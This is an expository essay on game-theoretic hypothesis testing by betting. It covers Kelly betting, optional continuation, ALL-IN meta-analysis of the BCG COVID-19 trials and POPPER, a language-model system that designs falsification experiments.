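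The two sides' mathematical claims are compatible. Brannath and Fischer's condition treats each score, including whatever led the tester to choose that bet, as a random quantity with an expected value, which in effect puts her decisions into the probability model. If we accept this, the inequality covers an improviser, and Shafer's complaint about a martingale chosen in advance no longer applies. If we don't, because we think it makes no sense to assign probabilities to a researcher's future ideas, his complaint still applies unless we fill in the missing bets.

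Shafer is right that theorems can't authorize anything, but the point applies equally to conventional tests. Brannath and Fischer also need something like Cournot's principle to get from a small probability of false rejection to doubt about a particular hypothesis. Which view to choose depends on what the user wants. A drug regulator who must limit how often ineffective drugs reach the market needs a guaranteed error rate, and so needs Brannath and Fischer's condition to hold. Someone who merely doubts a weather forecaster doesn't need that guarantee.

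### Betting strategies and conventional test martingales

Vovk proves that, in a simple setting, betting and conventional probability theory permit the same test martingales. In his game, Forecaster announces probabilities for every possible sequence of the remaining outcomes each morning. Skeptic buys tickets on these sequences and can sell them the next morning at the new prices.

Vovk compares two kinds of formula that turn the forecasts and outcomes into a number after each round. A game-theoretic test martingale gives Skeptic's capital when she starts with 1 and follows a fixed strategy that never takes her below 0. A measure-theoretic test martingale, in his sense, is a nonnegative formula that starts at 1 and keeps its expected value under every probability model in which the forecasts are correct given the information available. These models may contain any amount of hidden information,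 but the formula may use only the public forecasts and outcomes. Vovk proves that the two kinds of formula are the same. He also proves this for supermartingales, where Skeptic may throw away money and the expected value may fall.

The proof requires a finite set of possible outcomes in each round, a fixed finite number of rounds, and forecasts that give every possible sequence a positive probability. The earlier argument about conditional expectations proves half of the result, that a fair betting strategy produces a martingale whenever the forecasts are correct. The less obvious half is that a bettor can reproduce any conventional test martingale constructed from the visible forecasts and outcomes.

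So under these conditions the betting definition and the conventional definition give the same test martingales, though Vovk considers the conventional one more complicated and less natural. But both definitions involve a complete strategy or formula, so the theorem doesn't establish how an improviser who has neither should interpret her capital.

### Objections to the principle

The Royal Statistical Society published Shafer's *Testing by betting* with a long discussion. Several contributors questioned whether success at betting should count as evidence, or whether it can adequately replace familiar error rates.

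Philip Dawid, though sympathetic, asked whether Shafer's "warranty sets" come with a guarantee like that of confidence intervals. The method behind a 95% confidence interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time. To build a warranty set, the statistician works out how much a bettor would have made by betting against each possible value of an unknown quantity, and she keeps the values for which the bettor's money grew less than, say, 20-fold. Shafer replied that if each possible value determines probabilities for all the observations in advance, a warranty set at 20 is a 95% confidence set. For an unplanned series of experiments, equating the two would again require the demigod. He added that warranty sets always have a guarantee in terms of game-theoretic probability, but this is true by definition, because in that theory an event is improbable when a bettor can multiply her money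 by betting on it.

Ryan Martin argued that betting scores waste information, because they must be smaller than 1 divided by the p-value. Part of this loss is only apparent, because with a p-value of 0.01, nobody could have made 100 times her stake without knowing the result before she chose her bet. Shafer's favourite conversion rule, 1/√p − 1, turns this p-value into a score of 9. But another of his examples indicates that some of the loss is real. In it, measurement errors lie between −1 and 1 and have mean zero. Shafer describes a betting strategy that reaches a score of 20 whenever the average error after n measurements is more than 2.72/√n from zero, for any n. A tester who knows the full distribution of the errors and fixes one large n in advance needs only about 2.0/√n. The bettor's threshold is 36% higher, but she makes weaker assumptions and can stop at any time.

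Stephen Senn asked which bets are relevant. In gambling, you may bet on whatever you like as long as you put up the money and register the bet. In a clinical trial, a proper bet on the overall result may be irrelevant if measurements of the individual patients are available and would change the probabilities. Shafer conceded that warranty sets can share this problem with confidence intervals. The principle doesn't specify which measurements Forecaster should use in his probabilities or how the bettor should use them in her bets, so they have to decide for themselves.

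Another objection came from Harry Crane, who said that betting imaginary money is like what gamblers call a freeroll, a bet that you can win but not lose. Scientists who publish a false finding gain a publication while society is harmed, and Crane wanted them to risk real money. Shafer had written that he bets only to make a point, so the amount doesn't matter. His reply mentions Crane's proposal but doesn't really answer the argument about incentives. A tester who can't be hurt by losing has little reason to mention her lost bets, so imaginary money works only if something else makes her report them all.

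Christian Hennig worried that if scientists win only when they discredit the null hypothesis, the language of betting may encourage the desire for significant results that already distorts research. Shafer answered that he does want scientists to try very hard to win, including when they bet against their own predictions. He thinks journals could reduce the harm by accepting informative studies before anyone knows the results.

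Much of the case for the principle rests on Shafer's belief that people find it easy to understand. Dawid doubted that scientists would find betting natural, and participants in the online chat called for experiments. Judith ter Schure, a statistician who already favoured the method, promised to try to design one. Shafer instead imagined giving a teenager one of two reports. In the first, a professor bet against her weather app's rain forecasts for a year and turned $1 into $10. In the second, the professor built a statistical model, and the app's errors were of a size he would have expected only 1% of the time. Shafer asks which report she could repeat to a classmate.

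## Choosing the next bet

Any test variable gives Skeptic a valid test. Even a ticket that pays 1 whatever happens is valid, but it will never gain her any evidence. To make money, she has to favour outcomes that are more likely than Forecaster thinks. Her choice of ticket therefore always implies an opinion about the probabilities, even if she didn't have one when she chose it.

### Every bet is a likelihood ratio

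Let P(y) be Forecaster's probability for outcome y, and S(y) what Skeptic's ticket pays if y happens. The ticket has an expected value of 1, so

Σ S(y) × P(y) = 1.

The terms in this sum are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. If we call it Q, then Q(y) = S(y) × P(y), and wherever P(y) is positive,

S(y) = Q(y)/P(y).

Statisticians call such a ratio a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the outcome was under two distributions. Conversely, for any probability distribution Q, a ticket that pays Q(y)/P(y) is a fair bet, because its payoff is never negative and its expected value under P is Σ Q(y) = 1.

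Shafer calls Q the alternative implied by the bet. The ticket on a fair coin that pays 1.50 on heads and 0.50 on tails implies that heads has probability 0.75. An all-or-nothing bet, such as a fixed test, implies that the chosen event is certain, which hardly any researcher believes.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose Skeptic does have an opinion Q about the next outcome. On each of the four days in the weather test, she bought the ticket Q/P, and one reason to do so is that it maximizes the expected logarithm of her capital. To prove this, compare it with any other ticket, which we can write as R/P for some distribution R. Using the fact that ln x is never more than x − 1, and taking expected values under Q,

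E(ln R/P) − E(ln Q/P) = E(ln R/Q) ≤ E(R/Q) − 1 ≤ 0.

So no other ticket does better. Statisticians call this Kelly betting, after John L. Kelly, who proposed it in 1956.

Skeptic's capital is a product of payoffs, so its logarithm is a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. If her log capital rises by 0.05 a round on average, then after a large number n of rounds her capital will be roughly e^(0.05n), and she will eventually overtake anyone whose average is lower. The rule also suits an improviser because the logarithms add, so she does best for the total by maximizing this round's term, without needing to know what she will bet on later. Shafer adds the psychological reason that the difference between scores of 5 and 25 seems important, while the difference between 105 and 125 seems negligible.

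Maximizing the expected payoff leads to ruin. Suppose Forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and Skeptic thinks 0.5 is right. A ticket that pays only on dry weather pays 1/0.3, or 3.33, and is worth 1.67 by her probabilities. The Kelly ticket, which pays 0.714 on rain and 1.667 on dry weather, is worth only 1.19. A bettor who maximizes expected payoff therefore stakes everything on dry weather every time. If Skeptic is right, this bettor survives five rounds with probability 1/32, or about 3%. The expected capital is then 12.9, but this average comes from a 3% chance of 412 and a 97% chance of nothing. The Kelly bettor has at least about 0.19 after five rounds, even if it rains every day, and can keep betting.

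Kelly noted that maximizing the expected payoff would make sense for a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. A tester who multiplies her scores is reinvesting her winnings, so this reasoning does not apply to her.

### How much to hope for

A tester who takes her alternative seriously can work out in advance what score to expect. Shafer defines the implied target of a bet as

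S* = exp(E_Q(ln S)),

where E_Q is the expected value under the implied alternative. For a forecast of 0.7 and a belief of 0.5, the expected logarithm is 0.5 × ln 0.714 + 0.5 × ln 1.667 = 0.087, and the target is 1.09. Skeptic can hope to gain about 9% a round. To reach 20 she needs ln 20/0.087, or about 34 such rounds.

A cleverer way of betting would not shorten the average time by much. Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) prove in *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* that when the rounds are independent and alike, the average time to reach 1/α is at least ln(1/α) divided by the best achievable expected logarithm per round, which is again 34 here. Individual results vary widely. Even if Skeptic is right about the rain, after 34 rounds she has a 43% chance of holding 20 or more and an 11% chance of holding less than she started with.

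The implied target can show, before a study begins, that it is unlikely to produce strong evidence. In one of Shafer's examples, a measurement has a standard deviation of 10, with mean 0 under the null hypothesis and mean 1 under the alternative, so the implied target is only 1.005. If the measurement comes out at 30, the p-value is 0.00135, but the betting score is only 1.34 because the two hypotheses make almost the same predictions. In another example, the alternative has mean 37, and the target is 939. With a measurement of 16.5, a conventional test would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, but the bettor loses more than half her money because 16.5 is closer to 0 than to 37.

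### When Skeptic is unsure

Skeptic's alternative will usually be wrong to some degree. If the true distribution is T, her expected log gain in a round is

E_T(ln Q/P) = E_T(ln T/P) − E_T(ln T/Q).

The first term on the right is the most that anyone could gain against this forecast. The second is how much her own error reduces that gain. Each is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. To make money on average, she only has to be closer to the truth than Forecaster is by this measure.

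If she doubts that she is, she can stake less, spread her money over several alternatives, or use past outcomes to set her probabilities. The table shows how these choices would turn out over 40 days on which Forecaster always gives rain a probability of 0.7. The order of the rainy days does not affect the results.

| Rainy days out of 40 | Stakes everything on a belief of 0.5 | Stakes half on a belief of 0.5 | Splits her money between beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 | Uses a running estimate |
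|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32.7 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 4.1 |
| 24 | 1.10 | 2.47 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 28 (as forecast) | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 36 | 0.00004 | 0.01 | 52.4 | 13.1 |

**Smaller stakes.** If Skeptic stakes half as much, she bets as if she believed the probability of rain was 0.6, halfway between her 0.5 and the forecast. If 0.5 was right, she ends with less than half the capital the full stake would have given her, and she needs about 45 rounds instead of 34 to reach 20. The smaller stake does better if rain is a little more common than she thought, and it loses much less if Forecaster was right. But she still loses if she has misjudged the direction of Forecaster's error, as the last row shows.

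**Mixtures.** A Skeptic who suspects that the forecasts are wrong, but not in which direction, can split her money equally between two accounts. One always bets as if the chance of rain were 0.5, the other as if it were 0.9. Her combined bet is fair because an average of fair bets is fair. She always has at least half of what she would have had with all her money in the better account. If 0.5 is right, she needs about eight more rounds to reach the same capital as if she had bet only on 0.5, since her log capital grows by about 0.087 per round on average and ln 2/0.087 ≈ 8. The mixture does badly when the true chance lies between the two alternatives and neither account grows.

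Her combined bet changes as the accounts grow and shrink. On the first day the two beliefs average 0.7, the same as the forecast, so in effect she doesn't bet. If that day is dry, the first account holds five-sixths of her money, and on the second day she bets as if the chance of rain were 0.57.

**Estimates from past rounds.** The Skeptic in the last column has no opinion beforehand. Each morning she estimates the chance of rain as the number of rainy days so far plus ½, divided by the number of days so far plus 1. If she used the plain frequency instead, then after one dry day she would put the chance of rain at 0 and stake everything on dry weather, and the next rainy day would end her test.

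This rule is equivalent to a mixture over every possible fixed chance of rain, with weights that Thomas Cover and Erik Ordentlich proposed for investment portfolios. Sandoval and colleagues use Cover and Ordentlich's bound on how much such a mixture can lose. For a yes-or-no outcome, her capital after n rounds is at least 1/(2√(n + 1)) of what the best fixed belief, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. After 40 rounds, her capital is smaller than that by a factor of at most 12.8, and in the table the factor is about 8. This loss is large for a short test but matters less in a long one, because it grows with the square root of the number of rounds while successful capital grows exponentially.

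Bank risk models present the same difficulty. *On E-Backtesting* (2026), which tests forecasts of financial losses, notes that the bet with the fastest growth requires a distribution for the losses under the alternative, which may often be infeasible to specify. It describes a rule that estimates this distribution from earlier rounds. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) recommends a similar rule for choosing the settings of machine-learning models. Such rules assume that earlier rounds resemble the next one. If a forecaster arbitrarily switches from rain to temperature, a count of rainy days won't help Skeptic bet on the temperature, though Skeptic might still learn that the forecaster tends to exaggerate.

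### One alternative per round

A Skeptic who follows any of these rules exactly has a complete strategy, which gives her an alternative joint distribution for the whole sequence of outcomes. An improviser, like the Skeptic in the weather test, has no joint distribution, because she chooses only one distribution Qₜ in each round and none for the situations that never arose.

The case for Kelly betting can still be made without a joint distribution. The usual law of large numbers needs one, but Shafer points out that a game-theoretic version doesn't. In this version, an opponent treats Skeptic's own probabilities as forecasts and bets against them, as she does against Forecaster's. If no such opponent can multiply his money by a large factor, the average of her log payoffs will be close to the average of the values she expected, round by round. So if her probabilities withstand such betting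 and her targets stay well above 1, her capital will grow, even though both she and Forecaster are making up their moves as they go.

In the four-day weather test, the targets of Skeptic's bets were 1.09, 1.11, 1.37 and 1.25, which multiply to 2.07. She finished with 5.56, considerably more than her own probabilities led her to expect, but four rounds are too few for the averages to stabilize. An improviser can set a target for her next bet but not for the whole test. Skeptic could not have calculated the 2.07 on the first morning, because the later forecasts and her opinions of them did not exist yet.

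### Is the choice of bet arbitrary?

Two testers who see the same data can report very different scores. After 20 rainy days out of 40, the four Skeptics in the table hold between 4.1 and 32.7. A critic could reasonably object that the evidence depends on the tester's taste.

Conventional tests leave the statistician a similar choice. Shafer recalls how R. A. Fisher analyzed 26,306 throws of 12 dice to see whether fives and sixes came up too often. A general test of fit gave a p-value of 0.00003, while a test of the total number of fives and sixes gave about 1 in 5 million. Fisher explained that the first test checks for discrepancies of any kind and the second for one in particular. He had chosen two alternatives without stating either as a distribution.

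Brannath and Fischer acknowledge that the problem is worse for sequential tests. With a fixed sample size there is often a single most powerful test, whereas a sequential test can weight its stages in many ways. Their answer is the Kelly rule, which determines the bet once Skeptic has chosen an alternative. She still has to choose the alternative, but scientists often have opinions about what might be true if the null hypothesis isn't. Because she chooses before seeing the outcome, a poor alternative usually reduces the evidence she gets against the null hypothesis. A low score then suggests that she should try a different bet next time, and doesn't support the null hypothesis.

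In *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?*, Shafer says that a large score can be taken seriously only if it rests on plausible alternatives that the tester has good reason to consider. Otherwise people can dismiss it as "a lucky stab in the dark" or even a likely mistake. Suppose Forecaster gives hail at noon a probability of 0.001, and Skeptic stakes everything on it for no reason and wins. Her score is 1,000. If the forecast was right, her chance of winning was 1 in 1,000, the same as for a meteorologist who bet on hail after noticing something that suggested it. But we would have an explanation other than luck only for the meteorologist's win.

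Shafer's fundamental principle measures discredit by the final capital alone, but here he concedes that a reader may discount the capital after examining the reasons for the bet. The concession seems right, and it is workable because anyone who knows the forecast and the payoffs can calculate the implied alternative Q and judge whether it was sensible.

Comparing the score with the target helps here too. Shafer imagines a statistician who bets that a supposedly fair coin lands tails nine times in ten. If the first head comes on the tenth toss, her score is about 40, which is her target. If it comes on the hundredth, her score is more than 3 followed by 24 zeros, but under her hypothesis, 99 tails in a row had a probability below 0.000033. This result thoroughly discredits the hypothesis that the coin is fair, but she should doubt her alternative as well.

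### Choosing where to look

A tester can often choose which data to collect as well as how to bet on them. Suppose a drug company wants to know whether any of several doses of a treatment works. The null hypothesis is that none does. Sandoval and colleagues show that Skeptic may use all earlier results to pick the dose for each new patient, because her ticket is fair under the null hypothesis whichever dose she picks. Their method estimates how fast her capital could grow on each dose, adds an allowance for uncertainty, and picks the dose with the highest total. The allowance is large for a dose with few patients, so the method keeps checking neglected doses. In simulated trials with a threshold of 1,000, it took on average about 44% as long to reject the null hypothesis as taking the doses in turn or at random. In the long run, her capital grows at the same rate as if she had known the best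 dose and the best bet from the start.

Hsu and Shekhar (2025), in *Active Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting on Heterogeneous Data Sources*, consider a website that compares two versions of its recommendations and can observe one group of users at a time. Their rule usually picks the group in which the versions have differed most so far, but it sometimes picks a group at random, less often as the test goes on. They prove that these random picks lengthen the test more when there are more groups and when the second-best group is closer to the best. As the threshold gets higher, the added length becomes a negligible fraction of the whole test.

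Adaptive choice doesn't always help. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions by betting against each possible value. They compared picking questions to make Skeptic's wealth grow fast with picking them uniformly at random. In simulations with 500 questions, the growth-seeking rule did much worse than random picking for one simple kind of bet, even when it had the true probability of a correct answer to each question. That bet gives extra weight to questions the rule rarely picks, so Skeptic has to keep her stakes small to avoid losing everything if one of them comes up. Likelihood-ratio bets were less sensitive to this problem but more sensitive to wrong predictions, and no rule was best in every setting.

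In some problems, adaptation can't help even in theory. In *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) study experiments that vary several factors at once, where the tester bets that the factors' combined effect is too small to matter. They choose the allocation of users and the bet together to maximize worst-case growth. The best allocation spreads information evenly over all the directions in which an effect might lie, because favouring one direction would weaken another. Reallocating users in response to the data cannot improve the worst case. Adaptation can help the drug company because it needs only one dose that works, and early results can suggest which one.

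Of these studies, *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to improvised testing. It presents POPPER, a system in which a language model invents the experiments. POPPER takes a claim such as "this gene regulates that protein", proposes a test of one of its implications, runs it on existing data, and gets the p-value before designing the next test. It converts each p-value p into a payoff of 0.5/√p, multiplies the payoffs to get its capital, and accepts the claim if the capital reaches 10. In one example, the first experiment gave a p-value of 1 and halved the capital to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third failed to run, and after the fourth, which gave 0.00047, the capital stood at 30.78.

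POPPER wrongly accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of claims in three collections when the data were scrambled to make the null hypotheses true. These error rates were close to or below its nominal 10%. It accepted 63.8%, 58.0% and 59.1% of the claims that the researchers counted as true. When they instead combined the p-values by Fisher's method, a standard formula for a fixed set of independent tests, the error rates were 31.1%, 26.4% and 17.3%. Using a language model from 2024, POPPER performed about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists on one collection and worked 9.7 times faster.

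Huang and colleagues also had the language model estimate the likelihood ratios. Good estimates would have given the Kelly bet, but error rates rose to 15.2% and 18.0% on two of the three collections. A likelihood ratio is a fair bet only if its denominator is the probability under the null hypothesis, and nothing forced the model's estimates to meet that condition.

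## Changing the experiment as well as the bet

In the weather test, Skeptic improvised her bets while somebody else decided what to forecast. Scientists usually have to choose both the experiment and the bet. They design an experiment, work out what a theory predicts for it, look at the result and then design another. In 1952, R. A. Fisher described research as "a series of experiments each of which depends on what has gone before". His examples were a research unit that follows up its more promising results and a pilot survey that helps to plan later stages. Fisher wrote that Wald had introduced the sequential test, but that the sequential idea was much older.

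Shafer calls this further step optional continuation for Forecaster. A statistician and her colleagues brainstorm and design an experiment with outcome X₁. The theory they want to test gives X₁ a probability distribution P₁. After observing X₁, they brainstorm again and perhaps come up with an experiment that none of them had thought of, with outcome X₂ and distribution P₂. Neither the bets nor the probabilities follow a plan made in advance.

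### Which distribution is the team testing?

The product P₁ × … × Pₖ, the joint distribution under which the outcomes of the k experiments are independent, describes experiments that the team would have run whatever happened. A team that devises each experiment after seeing earlier outcomes has not tested that product. Suppose the theory gives the first experiment an even chance of a positive result. The result is positive, and the team devises a second experiment, in which the theory gives success a probability of 0.2. The product gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to a negative result followed by a success in the second experiment, but if the first result had been negative, the team might never have thought of that second experiment.

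A distribution for the whole investigation would have to cover every experiment the team might have devised instead. Shafer thinks only a demigod could write it down, because it includes probabilities for how the testers behave.

Philip Dawid's answer was that these unrealised branches shouldn't matter. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), he named his approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". In *Prequential Analysis*, he wrote that the approach treats data as "just one darned thing after another". Its central principle is that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts he actually made and the outcomes that followed. The statistician may then pretend that the experiments were independent, because this affects only the probabilities of things that never happened.

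For betting scores, we can check that the pretence is harmless. Suppose somebody does write down a distribution for the whole investigation, and let c be the probability that the team thinks of its second experiment after seeing the first result x₁. The probability of everything that happened is then P₁(x₁) × c × P₂(x₂). Skeptic's alternative gives it a probability of Q₁(x₁) × c × Q₂(x₂), since she has no special opinion about how the team thinks. The likelihood ratio is

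(Q₁(x₁) × c × Q₂(x₂)) / (P₁(x₁) × c × P₂(x₂)) = Q₁(x₁)/P₁(x₁) × Q₂(x₂)/P₂(x₂).

The unknown c cancels, leaving the product of her two payoffs. If she gave the positive result a probability of 0.7 and the later success 0.4, she now has 0.7/0.5 × 0.4/0.2 = 2.8. The result is the same whether the team was almost certain to think of the second experiment or had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so.

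A p-value lacks this protection because it also counts results that didn't occur, including results from different experiments the team would have run if earlier outcomes had differed. Dawid argued that statisticians could design significance tests, confidence intervals and Bayesian methods that don't depend on those unrun experiments, but this takes more work than multiplying payoffs.

As with the tip about the coin, Skeptic's bet stops being fair if the team's choice of experiment reveals more about the coming outcome than P₂ accounts for. This is hard to check afterwards unless the team recorded what it knew when it designed each experiment. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) also recommends keeping such a record for trials that change midway.

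### Principle 6

Shafer turns Dawid's insight into the sixth of his seven principles for testing. Principle 6 follows the same steps as Principle 5, except that before each round the team also constructs the experiment, possibly a new one, and selects a distribution Pₜ for its outcome. The team then chooses a test variable Sₜ for Pₜ. The team's capital sₜ measures the current evidence against the claim that the distributions selected so far are all valid. Principle 5 is the special case in which a single distribution, fixed at the start, supplies all the probabilities.

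Shafer doesn't recommend Principle 6. It is part of his attempt to do without bets, and he judges it "overly complex, ill-motivated, and impossible to teach without reference to betting". He found Dawid's idea appealing, but he recalls that other statisticians were confused about what they would be testing. Some mathematicians reply that they are testing one huge, partly unspecified distribution that includes the team's own actions. Shafer thinks this reply sounds paradoxical, which makes it useless for explaining results to scientists and the public.

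He also objects that Principle 6 requires a full probability distribution in every round, but the betting principle can work with less. Suppose a forecaster says only that he expects 5 mm of rain. Skeptic can buy a ticket that pays the number of millimetres divided by 5, which is never negative and has an expected value of 1 if his estimate is right. If 12 mm falls, she multiplies her money by 2.4, even though the forecaster gave no probability for any particular amount. Or suppose a forecaster updates the probability of an election result every day. Skeptic can buy a ticket on the result at today's price and sell it at tomorrow's, without waiting for the election.

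### An observer and a theory

The difficulty with the null hypothesis disappears when a theory gives probabilities for every experiment someone might choose. Shafer and Vovk use quantum mechanics as their example. They split Forecaster into two players, Observer and Quantum Mechanics. In each round, Observer decides what to measure, Quantum Mechanics gives the probabilities, Skeptic bets and Reality supplies the result. Formally, the game goes on forever, but Observer can effectively end it by making no more measurements, and Skeptic can do so by placing no more bets.

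For example, measuring an electron's spin along any axis gives one of two results, up or down. If the spin already points in a definite direction, the probability of "up" under the theory is cos²(θ/2), where θ is the angle between that direction and the measurement axis.

Suppose the spin points vertically upwards, and Observer chooses an axis tilted 60° to the right. The probability of "up" is cos² 30°, or 0.75. Skeptic suspects that this is too high and buys a ticket that pays 0.80 on "up" and 1.60 on "down". The result is "down", so she has 1.60. The measurement has also changed the electron, whose spin now points in the opposite direction to the tilted axis. Observer hadn't planned a second measurement, but she now decides to measure along the vertical, which is 120° from the new direction. According to the theory, the probability of "up" is now cos² 60°, or 0.25. Skeptic spends her 1.60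 on tickets that each pay 1.60 on "up" and 0.80 on "down". The result is "up", so she has 2.56.

If Observer had instead chosen the horizontal axis pointing right, the theory would have given "up" a probability of 0.067. The theory gives a probability of "up" for every axis. It gives no probabilities for which axis Observer will choose, but Skeptic doesn't need those to test it. So there is no joint distribution for the session, but this isn't a gap in the theory.

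In most sciences, researchers have to construct P₂ themselves. To do so, a biologist testing a claim about a gene needs assumptions about her samples and instruments that the claim doesn't contain.

### What a combined score is evidence against

The product of the scores from several experiments is evidence against the claim that all the forecasts were good. If Skeptic gets rich betting against quantum mechanics with a faulty detector, she has discredited the theory and the detector taken together, and she needs further experiments to find out which one is wrong.

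The same is true of several trials of one treatment. Ter Schure and Grünwald (2021), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, call the hypothesis under test the global null, meaning that the treatment has no effect in any trial. Suppose three trials score 40, 1 and 0.5. The product is 20, which is strong evidence that the treatment had an effect in at least one trial. That evidence comes from the first trial, so it doesn't show that the treatment works in all three.

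Skeptic can also average the scores instead of multiplying them. If she gives each study its own starting capital, Shafer's rule requires her to report her total final capital divided by her total initial capital. If the starting amounts are equal, this is the simple average of the scores. The table compares the two methods for a pair of studies.

| Scores | Reinvest everything in the second study | Stake half a unit on each study |
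|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 30 and 1 | 30 | 15.5 |
| 30 and 0.05 | 1.5 | 15.0 |

Reinvesting does much better when the two studies agree, but when they conflict, Skeptic can lose in the second study what she won in the first. Both methods are fair, but Skeptic has to choose between them before she sees the scores.

### Pooling trials while they are still running

ALL-IN ("Anytime Live and Leading INterim") meta-analysis is a method of statistically pooling several studies in which researchers can add any number of trials and update the result whenever new data arrive. Ter Schure and Grünwald explain it with the COVID-19 vaccine trials of 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted vaccines that prevented at least 50% of cases, and evidence that their efficacy was above 30%.

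Each new case is a round of betting on whether the patient had received the vaccine or the placebo. If the two groups are equally large, the patient comes from the vaccine group with probability 70/170, or 0.41, when the efficacy is 30%, and with probability 1/3 when it is 50%. The Kelly bet on 50% against 30% multiplies Skeptic's capital by 0.81 for a case in the vaccine group and by 1.13 for one in the placebo group. The Pfizer/BioNTech trial had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which turns 1 euro into about 118 million euros. CureVac's trial had 83 and 145 cases, which turns 1 euro into 1.84 euros. Its designers had hoped for an efficacy of 60% and planned on 160 cases, which gives an implied target of 104 euros.

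Skeptic can reinvest CureVac's 1.84 in another trial, and that trial's designers can use her current capital to plan it. If a meta-analysis needs a score of 400 and the first trial has reached 8, a new trial must multiply the score by 50, and its designers can choose its size accordingly. They may also use earlier results to decide which effect to bet on, as long as they fix the bet before seeing the new data it applies to.

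#### Healthcare workers, the elderly and two endpoints

Ter Schure and Grünwald's collaboration first applied the method to BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine that some immunologists thought might also protect against COVID-19. The collaboration included seven trials in healthcare workers and four in elderly people.

The steering committee thought BCG might act differently on younger and older immune systems, perhaps even helping one group and harming the other. Multiplying the scores of all eleven trials would still have tested the global null fairly, but benefits in one population and harms in the other could have cancelled out, as in the last row of the table. The committee therefore set up two meta-analyses. If nobody has any idea how to group the trials, ter Schure and Grünwald recommend averaging the scores.

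Differences in the size of the effect matter less. If BCG prevented 20% of infections in one trial, 25% in another and 50% in a third, all three would tend to raise the capital. But it would be unclear what a single pooled estimate represented. Conventional random-effects meta-analysis deals with this by modelling how the effect varies between trials. Its null hypothesis is then that the true effects average zero, with harm in some trials exactly balancing benefit in others. Ter Schure and Grünwald consider this a strange hypothesis to test.

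The trials also had two endpoints, infection and admission to hospital. The researchers split one unit of capital into four bets, because a large product over both endpoints would suggest that BCG affects at least one of them without identifying which. They put 0.05 on BCG reducing infections, 0.05 on its increasing them, and 0.45 on each direction for hospital admissions. A bet was conclusive if it grew to 20, which meant multiplying the stake by 400 for infections and by about 44 for admissions. Because the four bets together start with 1, the chance that any of them reaches 20 when BCG has no effect is at most 5%.

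#### What the BCG trials found

The smallest benefit that interested the committee was a 20% reduction in infections, or a hazard ratio of 0.8. The hazard ratio is the infection rate among people still at risk in the BCG group divided by the same rate in the comparison group. With equal groups, the corresponding bet multiplies the capital by 0.89 for an infection in the BCG group and by 1.11 for one in the comparison group.

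By late 2022, six trials in healthcare workers, with 4,433 participants, had recorded 251 infections in people who received BCG and 244 in people who didn't. If we treat the groups as equally large throughout, a bet of 1 on a benefit would have shrunk to about 0.02. The trials were also small for this bet. Even if BCG had prevented 20% of infections, the implied target for 495 infections would have been only 21, and the bet would have taken about 970 infections on average to reach 400.

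Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues (2026), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis*, report a pooled hazard ratio of 0.98 for seven trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.27. An update with ten trials is forthcoming. The interval is anytime-valid, meaning that it has at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true value, however often the researchers update it. To achieve this, it extends about three standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of the usual two. A conventional interval from the same data would run from 0.83 to 1.16 and so exclude the 20% benefit (a hazard ratio of 0.80), which the wider interval includes.

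This makes one of their claims puzzling. They write that the meta-analysis could conclude by the end of 2020 that BCG had no clinically relevant benefit, using interim data from two trials that had run during a winter wave in South Africa and a post-summer surge in the Netherlands. Yet the interval from seven trials still includes 0.8, and in 2022 the collaboration still hoped that more infections would let it exclude that value. An interval from 2020 might have excluded 0.8 by itself, and an anytime-valid method would let the researchers rely on it. In any case, the later data make a useful benefit look unlikely but don't quite rule it out.

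The interval is wider because it protects against what ter Schure and colleagues call accumulation bias. A promising but false result attracts further trials, while a disappointing one may end the research, so which trials exist depends on earlier results. Five of the seven BCG trials stopped recruiting early. Nobody can be sure whether discouraging results influenced this, but the method is valid either way. When no such influence is possible, the extra width is unnecessary. For example, five trials of the mpox drug tecovirimat started under a common protocol without regard to one another's results, and ter Schure and colleagues recommend conventional intervals for them.

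#### Were the BCG bets fair?

Each bet had to be fair given everything the researchers knew when they placed it, and randomization largely ensured this. If BCG does nothing, the probability that the next person to fall ill comes from the BCG group equals that group's share of the people still at risk. This holds even when infections spread through a hospital ward in clusters, because BCG would not change anyone's chance of infection. The probability could differ if people who knew they had received BCG took more risks or got tested less often, which is possible in any trial that compares a vaccine with no vaccine instead of a placebo.

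The committee also chose its smallest effect of interest and its thresholds without seeing any results, and it decided whether to include each trial before anyone in the discussion knew that trial's results. The statistician who handled the data did not attend these meetings. The collaboration therefore met the requirement about as well as a medical study can, partly because it improvised very little in its bets, which followed a fixed rule. The unplanned parts were the number of trials, their timing and their length.

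### Experiments devised by a language model

POPPER, the system Huang and colleagues built, improvises far more. One language model designs each experiment after seeing the earlier results, and a second runs it. With up to three experiments per claim in one collection and up to five in the other two, POPPER kept its error rates near or below the 10% limit. Allowing more experiments increased the share of true claims it accepted, and the error rate stayed under control.

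The results depended heavily on the language model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, POPPER wrongly accepted 23% of claims in one collection and 78% in another. With OpenAI's o1, the rates were 9% and 3%.

POPPER roughly matched nine human researchers, who each tested two claims about genes that might regulate the immune protein interleukin-2. It ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests as they did. Only nine of the 18 claims were false, so one mistake changes the error rate by 11 percentage points, and the study could have missed a large difference between POPPER and the researchers.

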